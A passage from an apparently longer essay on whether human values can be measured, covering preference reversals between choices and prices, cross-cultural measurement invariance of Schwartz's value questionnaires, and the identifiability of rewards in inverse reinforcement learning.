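All these scores come from one way of asking. In 1971 two psychologists tried asking about the same things in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 0.99 to win $4 | 0.01 to lose $1 | $3.95 |
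| Long shot | 0.33 to win $16 | 0.67 to lose $2 | $3.94 |

Students first said which bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

Suppose a student picks a safer bet over a long shot, but asks $4 to sell the safer bet and $6 to sell the long shot. The student's preferences are then circular, because the student prefers the long shot to $5 in cash, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot.

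Of 173 students, 127 reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, by putting a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the pattern. Carelessness about imaginary money doesn't explain it either, because 14 students who played for real money after long individual instruction still reversed in more than half the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

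One student from the real-money experiment chose the safer bet three times in a row. He priced it at 400 points each time, and priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed him afterwards, he said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who name a price for a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough, whereas people who choose between bets have no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. People were more likely to price the long shot above the safer bet when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, but the size of the prize did not affect which bet they chose. The size of the possible loss affected their choices but not their prices.

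### Two readings

Many psychologists take such results to show that people construct preferences when someone asks for them. On this reading, the student had no ranking of the two bets before being asked. Asking for a price produced a different answer from asking for a choice, and neither answer is more accurate, because there was no prior ranking to measure. If values are like this, a nurse who puts duty above pay in an interview but does the reverse when choosing shifts has not misreported a value in either case.

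People may instead have stable values but express them with error, as the music students may have done when they ranked similar records.

If a stable value lies behind people's noisy answers, repeating the questions should cancel out the errors, and the results from different ways of asking should converge. If each way of asking instead produces its own answer, repetition should make each result more precise without narrowing the gap between them.

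### Circles that may not be circles

Before comparing methods, researchers need to know whether people choose consistently within one method. People often answer the same question differently on different days, so the axioms need to be restated in terms of probabilities. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a person chooses a over b. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) distinguishes two conditions that apply when P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(a, c) to be at least 1/2, while strong stochastic transitivity requires P(a, c) to be at least as large as the larger of P(a, b) and P(b, c).

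- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires P(a, c) to be at least 1/2.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires P(a, c) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

Strong transitivity is what we should expect if probabilities reflect distances on a scale, since a is then further from c than from b.

Davidson and Marschak had 17 Stanford students make 319 choices each over three sessions. A pilot study had shown that students remembered their earlier answers, so they never offered the same pair of bets twice. They measured consistency by counting circles in sets of three related choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone choosing by coin toss would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The students produced circles in 13.4 per cent of cases in the first session, 10.5 in the second and 7.4 in the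 third. Davidson and Marschak calculated that people who satisfy strong transitivity would produce circles in about 14 per cent of cases on average, assuming that every set of probabilities satisfying it was equally likely. Circles were also more common when the bets had nearly equal average payoffs, as one would expect if the circles were slips.

These results suggest that the choices were consistent rather than random, but the test was weak for individual students, because a student choosing at random had a 24 per cent chance of meeting its rule for accepting weak transitivity.

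Eleven years later the psychologist Amos Tversky reported people whose majority choices did go in circles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted 110 studies since 1985 that took this to show violations of transitivity or of rational choice models generally, but they argue that it does not. They imagine an adviser who chooses where to meet her student. She prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building on each of those days, and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, so her ranking on any one day is transitive.

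Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether some mixture of orderly rankings could have produced the choices. For any three options, this requires

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1.

The adviser passes the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser prefers a to b and b to c 90 per cent of the time, but a to c only 70 per cent of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but fail this test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1, so no timetable of rankings could produce them.

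Tversky had selected eight people from 18 because they seemed prone to circular choices, yet Regenwetter and colleagues found only one significant violation among them. They then tested 18 new people on three sets of gambles, repeating every pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices broke the condition significantly, both from the same person. Chance alone would produce two or three. The test had reasonable power, rejecting 77 per cent of 1,000 patterns picked at random from those that break the condition, but a mild tendency to intransitivity would be harder to detect.

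This is good evidence against widespread circular preferences, but the condition allows a person's ranking to change from one question to the next, and nobody could put such a person's preferences on a single scale. The adviser is a hopeful case because, although her preferences change, she always wants a short walk, and anyone who knows her timetable can predict her choices from that aim. No one has found a similar explanation for the gamblers' changing choices.

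*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts two explanations for why a person's choices vary. In one, the person draws a fresh ranking of the options for each question. In the other, the person keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of questions, and random slips cause the variation. If people draw a fresh ranking each time, two answers to the same question given a few minutes apart should agree no more often than two given a week apart. If their true preferences last for at least the block, the answers given minutes apart should agree more often.

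### What repetition shows

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested the two readings directly. They needed repeated choices because noise alone can produce a pattern in one-off answers that looks systematic. For example, 100 people might value a long shot and a safer bet equally on average, but vary more in their judgements of the long shot. If they were offered a sum somewhat above that average, each might prefer the long shot to the sum 27 per cent of the time, and the safer bet to the sum only 7 per cent of the time. About 13 of them would then choose in the circle that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, and only about three in the opposite one.

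Loomes and Pogrebna tested how 184 people at the University of Warwick valued two bets, a safer one with a 0.8 chance of £12 and a long shot with a 0.25 chance of £50. Participants chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, four times for each sum. The sum at which a person took the bet about half the time counted as its value to that person. Participants also stated each bet's value directly four times, by moving a slider, and chose between the two bets eight times.

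| | Value inferred from repeated choices | Value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet, average | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Long shot, average | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People whose values contradicted their usual choice between the bets | 13 | 118 |

The reversals nearly vanished when the values came from people's choices, as we would expect if people have stable values but make some errors. They were widespread when people stated their values directly, and averaging did not remove them. Eighty-five people chose the safer bet all eight times, although they had valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

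The direct valuations were also consistent. People who put a high value on one long shot tended to put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But although people were consistent within each method, the correlation between a person's stated value for the long shot and the value inferred from that person's choices was only 0.17.

Both readings are too simple. People's answers within each procedure are orderly and distinguish one person from another, so there is something stable to measure. But the two procedures can't be measuring the same quantity with random error, since no amount of random error would make the long shot worth nearly three times as much on the slider. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either answer the true preference. The result is close to Bridgman's view that two procedures define two concepts, except that it is an empirical finding and could have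 come out differently.

### Keeping only the rankings that hold in every frame

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to proceed without deciding which answer is true. They separate the options from the frame, meaning anything about how or when a person chooses that should not affect how good the options are. One option counts as unambiguously better than another if, in every frame, the person never chooses the second when both are available.

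Suppose the hospital's rota form sometimes comes with night shifts already ticked and sometimes blank. The nurse keeps nights on the ticked form and picks days on the blank one, but refuses the understaffed ward on both. The rule ranks every other ward above the understaffed one and leaves nights and days unranked. It never ranks options in a circle as long as the person always chooses something, because if all the options in a circle were offered together, any choice would contradict the ranking.

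This rule leaves many comparisons undecided. Loomes and Pogrebna's averages give a rough idea of how many, if we treat stating a value as another way of choosing between a bet and money. The safer bet is better than any sum below £8.18 and worse than any sum above £8.87, which leaves a gap of 69 pence undecided. For the long shot, the gap runs from £6.55 to £18.32. Only 39 of the 184 people chose the same bet all eight times and also gave it the higher median value, so the rule would not rank the two bets for the other 145. Loomes and Pogrebna chose bets that were likely to provoke reversals, so the rule should decide other comparisons more often, but a scale of value would be most useful for close comparisons.

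Noise makes the rule even harder to satisfy. Forty of the 184 people chose each bet at least once in the eight straight choices, so by this rule they have no ranking even within a single frame. A researcher can allow occasional slips, but then has to say how many.

Bernheim and Rangel would also let researchers discard frames in which people misunderstand their options. If the slider misleads people about the long shot, we can discard the stated values and recover most of the ranking. But this requires separate evidence that the slider misleads, because a mismatch between the stated values and the choices doesn't show which of them is wrong.

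### Better prediction and the test that is missing

More data and better models could improve predictions of people's choices without finding a steady value behind them. A program trained on Loomes and Pogrebna's results could predict that people will take the safer bet and then price the long shot higher. It would become more accurate by learning how people answer each kind of question, without containing any one number for what the long shot is worth to a person.

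Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. They fitted explicit formulas for each customer's tastes and measured how closely the customer's purchases followed them. Customers who fitted well in one period tended to fit well in another, more so than with the efficiency index alone, but there was still no link between consistency in the supermarket and consistency in the experiment. The supermarket result also shows only how steadily people followed a formula, not whether they went on wanting the same things.

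To settle the question, an experiment has to use things people care about more than small bets. Researchers could study how several hundred nurses weigh duty, pay and quiet by asking them to choose between shifts, to name the bonus they would accept to give something up, and to divide a fixed number of hours between wards. They would repeat each set of questions over several months, varying the details so that nobody could answer from memory. They would then work out each nurse's priorities separately from each procedure. If the nurses have stable values that they express with error, agreement between the procedures should keep rising with the number of repetitions until it matches the agreement within each one. If the procedures create the answers, agreement between them should level off well below that, as it did for the long shot. In that case, a researcher could report what duty is worth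 in bonuses or in hours, but not how much a nurse values it.

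## Whether the same values can be measured in everyone

A measure of duty that worked perfectly for nurses in Lisbon might fail for nurses in Seoul. The translated questions might mean something slightly different, or people in one city might be more likely to agree with any statement they read.

People who call a value such as security universal may be making any of three claims:

1. Everyone values security at least to some extent.
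2. Everyone ranks it in about the same place among their values.
3. The same answer on a questionnaire indicates the same concern for security everywhere.

The first claim could be true and the second false if everybody cares about safety but some people rank it first and others ninth. The third claim is about the questionnaire rather than values, but most of the evidence for the first two comes from questionnaires, so that evidence depends on the third claim.

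### Same pattern, same loadings, same intercepts

Measurement invariance means that an instrument relates to what it measures in the same way in every group. In the factor model, a person's answer equals an intercept, plus a loading multiplied by the trait, plus error. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, depending on which parts of this equation are the same in every country.

| Level | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
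|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions indicate which value | Whether people distinguish the same values |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly a value is related to age, voting and so on |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Countries' average scores |

The configural level fails if a question about obeying rules indicates conformity in one country and security in another. The metric level fails if the same increase in concern for security raises answers by one point in one country and half a point in another.

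A failure at the scalar level is easier to miss. Suppose people in countries A and B value security equally. They rate two Schwartz-style portraits on a scale from 1 to 6, one of someone who avoids danger and one of someone who wants a strong state to protect its citizens. The word for "strong" sounds warmer in B's language, so the second portrait's intercept is half a point higher there. Both loadings are 1, and we set the average level of the trait to 0 in both countries.

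| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True concern for security | 0 | 0 |
| Average answer, avoids danger | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average answer, wants a strong state | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Average security score | 3.90 | 4.15 |

Country B appears to value security a quarter of a point more than country A, even though people in both countries value it equally. Surveying another 10,000 people would only make the researcher more confident in this mistake. The same measurement bias could also hide a real difference. If people in A valued security a quarter of a point more than people in B, the two countries would get the same score.

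Correlations within each country stay the same, because adding half a point to everyone's answer in B doesn't change whether older people there score higher than younger ones. The researcher can still compare how age relates to security in the two countries.

If people in B cared more about security, they should score higher on both portraits, but they do so only on the second. A model that forces the intercepts to be equal will therefore fit badly, which signals a problem. But the answers can't be used to tell which portrait is at fault. It may be that people in B really do value security half a point more and the first portrait reads half a point too low there.

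The test can also miss the problem. If both portraits sounded warmer in B's language, and this raised each answer by half a point, the answers would rise together, just as they would if people there cared more about the value. The model would fit perfectly, but the comparison would still be wrong. A fair comparison of averages should therefore meet scalar invariance, but meeting it doesn't guarantee fairness.

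### Twenty countries

In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested the 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire, using answers from 39,596 people in the European Social Survey of 2002 and 2003. The data covered 20 countries, all but one of them European. The usual measure of fit for the models used in such tests is 1 when the fit is perfect, and many researchers want at least 0.90.

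Davidov and colleagues could not separate all ten of Schwartz's values in any country. Some pairs were too closely related to be separated in the model, and the number of distinct values ranged from five to eight across countries. They therefore merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven. Nearly all the pairs that had to be merged in individual countries were neighbours on Schwartz's circle, as his theory would suggest. The questionnaire may also have been too short to separate the values, since it had only two portraits for most of them.

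After Davidov and colleagues let four portraits count towards a second value, the seven-value model had a fit of 0.91. When they forced the loadings to be equal in all 20 countries, the fit stayed at 0.91, although other statistics suggested that the loadings varied somewhat. When they forced the intercepts to be equal, the fit fell to 0.82. They concluded that the metric level held but the scalar level did not. Researchers could therefore compare how values relate to things such as attitudes to immigration in the 20 countries, but could not rank all the countries by how much their people valued security.

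Davidov and colleagues could still compare some countries by letting a few intercepts differ. For Denmark and Spain, they let five differ and kept at least two equal for each value. They estimated that Spaniards valued security 0.91 points more than Danes did, and conformity and tradition 0.10 points more, while Danes valued hedonism 0.40 points more.

Some of these differences are more certain than others. Only two of the four portraits for conformity and tradition kept equal intercepts, and the software used the same answers to select which intercepts to free. A difference as small as 0.10 could easily depend on that selection. The difference in security is much larger, but it is based on only two portraits, and a fault shared by both would not be detected. Comparability also does not carry over from one pair of countries to another. Denmark could be compared with both Spain and Belgium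 on all seven values, but Spain and Belgium could be compared with each other on only five.

A later study, *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values in the European Social Survey* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018), required intercepts and loadings to be approximately rather than exactly equal. It used answers from 274,447 people in 15 countries over six rounds of the survey. The weaker condition held in almost every round for openness to change and self-enhancement, but only in some of the countries for concern for others and for conservation, which includes security.

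### Forty-nine cultural groups

In the widest test, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) gave 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 languages a questionnaire of 57 portraits, three for each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. They tested four broad families of values separately. They allowed the fit to fall by no more than 0.01 at each new level and also set limits on other measures of fit.

| Family of values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
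|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement, after changes to the model | 0.963 | 0.942 | 0.820 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch report that concern for others, conservation and openness reached metric invariance and that self-enhancement came close. Their results support this for the first two, but openness is borderline, and the fit for self-enhancement fell by about twice the limit. None of the four came near scalar invariance. The results therefore support the same kind of comparisons as in Europe, but across a much wider range of countries.

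When Schwartz and Cieciuch combined all the groups, the 19 values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order. Every group closely resembled this overall pattern on one of the circle's two dimensions. On the other dimension, 40 groups closely resembled it, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not.

The model for self-enhancement also fitted worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is hard, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest, such as wealth, status and success. Another possibility is that people with less experience of questionnaires answer them less precisely. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by interviewing people in those countries about wealth and status instead of giving them a questionnaire.

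The forty-nine cultural groups also don't represent all of humanity. In most places, researchers recruited whoever was convenient, and only two of the groups were African. The Ghanaian sample was 400 people with an average age of 23 who answered in English. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, improved the coverage of China by testing the questionnaire on 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, and found that it measured the 19 values consistently. But a study within China can't establish that a Chinese score means the same as a Brazilian one.

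### Whether people rank values alike

Schwartz and Cieciuch say that metric invariance is enough to compare the order in which different cultures rank their values. This seems too generous. If people in one country agree half a point more with every portrait, subtracting each person's average will remove the difference. But if the difference affects only one portrait, as in the example of the strong state, it can move security up or down the ranking.

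A fault in one portrait matters more when the values' scores are close together. Each value has three portraits, so a half-point fault in one changes the value's score by about 0.17. In the middle group of the 49, caring for people close to oneself scored 0.79 above a person's average answer and power over other people scored 1.40 below it, so no plausible fault in one portrait could reverse their order. But safety in society scored 0.32 above the average, personal safety 0.28 and pleasure 0.23, so a half-point fault could move pleasure from below both kinds of safety to above them.

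The data therefore suggest that most of these groups rank kindness near the top and power near the bottom, but they don't support a universal ranking of the values in between. Even power's low rank may not reflect what people value. If people everywhere are reluctant to admit that they like telling others what to do, power will come last in every country even if they don't value it least.

### Tests of universal needs

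Researchers test whether needs are universal mainly by asking people whether their needs are met and how well their lives are going. In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener did this with Gallup World Poll data from 123 countries. People whose needs were met reported higher well-being in every region. Food and shelter were most closely related to how people rated their lives overall, and good relationships and respect to positive feelings. These links were largely independent of whether a person's other needs were met, which doesn't fit well with Maslow's ordering of needs.

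Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues tested the three needs of self-determination theory in *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures* (2015). They surveyed 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. They asked about both satisfaction and frustration, because being rejected by others is worse than not feeling close to them. After checking that the questionnaire worked similarly in the four countries, they found that satisfaction of each need predicted well-being, and frustration of each predicted ill-being, to about the same extent in all four.

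The links were no weaker among people who said they didn't much want the need met, which is what we should expect of a need. The study is therefore evidence for universal needs, but not for universal values.

In 2018 Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda published *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, a meta-analysis of studies from the United States and East Asia. They found no significant difference between the two regions in how strongly autonomy correlated with well-being. Critics had doubted that autonomy matters as much in East Asia as in the West.

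All these correlations could be partly due to how people answer questions. Suppose a cheerful answering style accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in each of two sets of reports, one about people's needs and one about their well-being. The two sets of reports will then correlate at 0.30 even if needs and well-being are otherwise unrelated. If people everywhere have this habit, the correlation will appear in every country, and the questionnaires may still pass every test of invariance.

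Tay and Diener's results are hard to explain entirely in this way. A general habit of cheerful answers should strengthen all the links alike, but different needs were related to different parts of well-being. Some of the questions were also fairly factual, such as whether people had gone hungry in the past year. People in countries where others' needs were met also rated their own lives more highly, whatever their own situation. One person's mood can't explain that, although a national style of answering might.

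The four-country study is more exposed to this objection. Its questions about satisfaction and well-being are mostly positive, while those about frustration and ill-being are mostly negative, so some of the pattern could come from people responding differently to positive and negative wording. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since people who are depressed for other reasons may come to see their friends as distant. These studies make it likely that the proposed needs are related to well-being in many cultures, but a correlation between two self-reports doesn't establish that an unmet need causes harm.

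### Whether failures of invariance matter

Some researchers think countries can still be compared when scalar invariance fails. The political scientist Christian Welzel measures what he calls emancipative values by averaging attitudes to matters such as gender equality and divorce. Critics objected that his index failed tests of invariance. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) answered that researchers who care most about whether the questions are consistent with one another end up discarding indexes that have strong and meaningful links to other variables.

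Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that a measure can fail invariance tests for arithmetic reasons. Suppose 98 per cent of people in a country agree with one statement about safety and 80 per cent agree with another. Even if everyone who agrees with the second also agrees with the first, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed about 0.29, because almost nobody disagrees with the first. In a country where half the people agree with each statement, the correlation could be as high as 1. A factor model may then find different loadings in the two countries even though everyone understands the statements in the same way. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failure of invariance doesn't prove a difference in understanding, and that such failures have little effect on how a measure relates to other variables.

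In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) dispute both the premises and the conclusion of Welzel and colleagues' argument. Welzel and colleagues treat a value as a summary of its questions, like socio-economic status, so the answers don't have to correlate. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this approach isn't sufficiently justified by theory and has disadvantages for checking whether a measure is valid. They also argue that comparing a measure's correlations with other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable.

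Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree with Welzel that applying one kind of invariance test to unsuitable data can mislead researchers. But they warn that an expected correlation can appear even when the scores are biased. For instance, if people in richer countries are more willing to agree with statements about freedom, freedom scores will rise with national income whether or not people there value freedom more. A theory that predicts a link between national income and valuing freedom will seem to be confirmed.

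In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel's group replied to both critiques that it had shown, with a mathematical proof and data, that scales with fixed ends produce failures of invariance when countries' averages differ. The proof establishes that this can happen, but not that it explains any particular failure. Researchers can check whether answers pile up at one end of the scale. If they don't, translation and different styles of answering become more likely explanations. Researchers can also model the probability of each answer, as the Rasch model does, which allows for the ends of the scale instead of assuming a straight-line relationship between the value and the answers.

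Kusano and colleagues (2025) side with Welzel in *The mismeasure of culture*. They point out that psychologists developed invariance tests to make the selection of individuals fair, for example in exams, where differences between groups were supposed to be irrelevant. Researchers who compare cultures are looking for those differences.

One example is a questionnaire, given in 30 countries, about how fair people think their society is. In Serbia and Lebanon, most people agreed that the system was unfair, so answers varied little and the factor model fitted badly. Yet the countries' average scores correlated at 0.60 with indicators of how well each country was governed. An adjustment meant to bring the questionnaire closer to invariance cut the spread between countries from 0.70 to 0.14, and moved Serbia and Greece from well below India to slightly above it.

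This is good evidence that discarding or adjusting data to pass an invariance test can remove real differences, but it is less helpful for values. Beliefs about whether a society is fair should be related to how well it is governed, so an outside indicator gives some idea of what scores to expect. Nobody has an indicator of how much Serbs should be expected to value security. Schwartz's claim that hardship makes people value security more gives at most the direction of a difference, not its size.

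*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues, agrees that invariance alone should not decide which comparisons researchers may make, but questions their reliance on correlations with outside indicators. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries.

This middle position seems right, as long as researchers say how large a fault would overturn their result. In the example of countries A and B, a half-point fault in one of two portraits created a difference of 0.25. Such a fault would have to be almost four times as large to produce the gap of 0.91 in security between Spain and Denmark.

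Welzel's argument also implies that factor models cannot detect a value that everyone holds equally, because these models rely on differences between people. If everyone in a country valued safety to exactly the same degree, their answers about safety would vary only by error and would not correlate, so the model would not find that value. A factor for security in all 49 groups would mean that people in each group differ in how much they value security, and some of them might not value it at all.

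### What would settle the question

Each of the three claims needs its own evidence, and the claim about the questionnaire has to come first. *Advancing Comparative Research* (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for comparative surveys that draws on causal inference, research on cultural bias and the study of survey errors. More factor analysis would not be enough, because it can't distinguish a real difference from a fault that affects every question alike.

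Researchers could detect such a fault by giving bilingual people the questionnaire in one of their two languages, chosen at random. If the portrait of someone who wants a strong state scores half a point higher in B's language, the wording is probably responsible. Bilingual people may differ from other people in their country, so researchers should also ask people in both countries to rate the same fictional person, such as a sailor who gives up a well-paid job after a storm. If people in B rate safety as more important to the sailor than people in A do, they are probably using the scale differently, and researchers can correct people's ratings of themselves for this difference.

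With a corrected questionnaire, researchers could ask people in each country to choose between pairs of values, then compare the resulting rankings. To find out whether everyone holds a value, they would have to look at individuals as well as averages, and include people surveys rarely reach, such as those who can't read.

Needs require a different test, because the harm from an unmet need has to be measured by something other than another questionnaire. Hospitals in several countries could let nurses on randomly chosen wards decide their own shifts, then compare sick leave and resignations with those on other wards. If autonomy is a universal need, nurses without this choice should do worse in every country, including nurses who said they didn't want it. If they do just as well in one country, researchers would first need to check whether nurses there had found autonomy in another part of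 their work.

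## Whether behaviour singles out one set of values

Suppose a nurse chooses with perfect consistency, and a researcher records every choice throughout the nurse's career. Small samples and bad translations would no longer be a problem, but the complete record might still fit more than one account of what the nurse values.

Computer scientists have studied the most exact form of this question because they want machines to learn goals from examples. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an agent a reward function, which states numerically what the agent should try to achieve, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000, they already knew that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

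The agent is always in some state, such as working on the day ward. It chooses an action, which earns a reward r and moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If every move has a reward of zero, all ways of behaving earn the same total. Whatever the nurse does is then optimal, so the zero reward fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this kind of case pathological. We can rule it out by requiring the observed behaviour to earn more than the alternatives, but many less obvious reward functions meet that requirement.

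### Liking nights or putting up with them

Suppose a nurse on the day ward can move to a specialist post now, or do a year of nights first and then enter the post at a higher grade. The nurse counts each year half as much as the one before, so γ is 0.5. Moving now is worth 3, a year of nights is worth −1, and entering the post at the higher grade is worth 10. Doing nights first is therefore worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, more than the 3 from moving now, so the nurse volunteers for nights.

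Potential-based shaping changes these rewards without changing the choice. We give each state any number Φ, called its potential, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each move. Let Φ be 1 for the day ward, 6 for the night ward and 0 for the specialist post, where the example ends.

| Move | Old reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day ward to specialist post | 3 | 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 |
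| Day ward to night ward | −1 | 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Night ward to specialist post | 10 | 0.5 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |

With the new rewards, moving now earns 2 and doing nights first earns 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Both totals have fallen by 1, the potential of the day ward, so doing nights first is still better by the same margin. The margin stays the same whatever potentials are chosen, because each move adds the potential of the state it leads to and the next move subtracts it, leaving only the potential of the starting state.

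Yet the two reward functions describe different people. The first nurse dislikes nights but puts up with them for the sake of the post, while the second likes nights and cares much less about the post. We cannot tell which nurse we are watching, however many choices between these two routes we observe.

### What mistakes reveal

People don't always take the best option, so most algorithms assume that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually picks better options and picks wrongly more often when the options are close. If Q is the total that an action leads to, including discounted later rewards, and λ is the amount of noise, then for any two actions a and b

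ln(P(a)/P(b)) = (Q(a) − Q(b))/λ.

This is the same curve as in the Rasch model. As with Thurstone's judges, the proportions now show distances as well as order. If λ is 1, the nurse with totals of 4 and 3 will choose nights 73 per cent of the time. A reward of zero everywhere predicts 50 per cent, so the record rules it out. But the shaped rewards give totals of 3 and 2, which also predict 73 per cent.

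Cao and colleagues proved that the remaining freedom amounts to one arbitrary number for each state. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The behaviour supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A researcher can therefore decide how good it is to be in each state, v(s), in any way at all. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, the reward function

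r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

will reproduce the behaviour exactly.

Economists face the same problem when they model how people make a series of choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with those of computer scientists. One reward function that always fits is the logarithm of how often the person does each thing, which is the formula above with every v set to 0 and λ set to 1. It describes someone who never thinks ahead and who most enjoys the things they do most often.

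To get a single answer, economists often assume a value for the reward of one action in each state. In a model of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the reward for giving up the story is assumed to be zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is far from harmless. If it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, but the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

Romeo's case showed that choices alone can't separate what people want from what they believe, and their patience is a third unknown. As in Ramsey's method, knowing one of the unknowns can reveal another. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so researchers have used their serves to infer what they believe about where to aim.

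*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the ambiguity result from finite sets of states to much more general state spaces. In a fixed environment, behaviour still identifies rewards only up to shaping and changes to rewards in situations the agent never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this limit "a fact about the model" rather than a quirk of any estimation method.

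### Watching the same values in different circumstances

Data from a second set of circumstances can distinguish the two nurses. Suppose a colleague has the same values but is less patient, and counts each year only 0.3 times as much as the one before. Under the old rewards, doing nights first is worth −1 + 0.3 × 10 = 2 and moving now is worth 3, so the colleague should choose nights first 27 per cent of the time. Under the shaped rewards, the same options are worth 2.2 and 2, so the colleague should choose nights first 55 per cent of the time.

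If the researcher sees 27 per cent, the second account is wrong. The researcher can also work out that the higher-grade post is worth 10, because the advantage of nights fell by 2, from 1 to −1, when the weight on the post fell by 0.2.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Observing a person's choices under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of rules about what leads to what, determines their reward function up to an added constant, provided the function stays the same. The proof assumes that the researcher knows the discount factors, the rules and the amount of noise, and that people choose exactly as the noisy model predicts. Researchers can't directly observe a person's discount factor, so varying the rules is more practical. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016)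 that a small number of environments is enough if the agent chooses optimally and the experimenter can design the environments freely.

The experimenter also has to choose which environments to use. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first try each available environment, then repeatedly pick the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain and matter for predicting behaviour elsewhere. In their experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. They assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the amount of noise is known. If the agent departs from the model, the results have an extra error proportional to how badly the agent chooses.

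All these results require values to stay the same when circumstances change. This is a reasonable assumption for a robot, but Schwartz found that people come to care more about values they can easily act on. A hospital that changes its rules to find out what nurses value might therefore change what they value. Short trials would reduce this risk, and restoring the old rules would show whether the nurses go back to their old choices.

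### When the ambiguity is harmless

Different kinds of evidence leave different things undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data would each leave undetermined, even with unlimited data from a single environment.

| Unlimited data | What the data leave open |
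|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Shaping, and how the reward for a risky action is divided among its outcomes |
| Noisy choices between whole histories | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and moves nobody can reach |
| Noisy choices between stretches of history of any length | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

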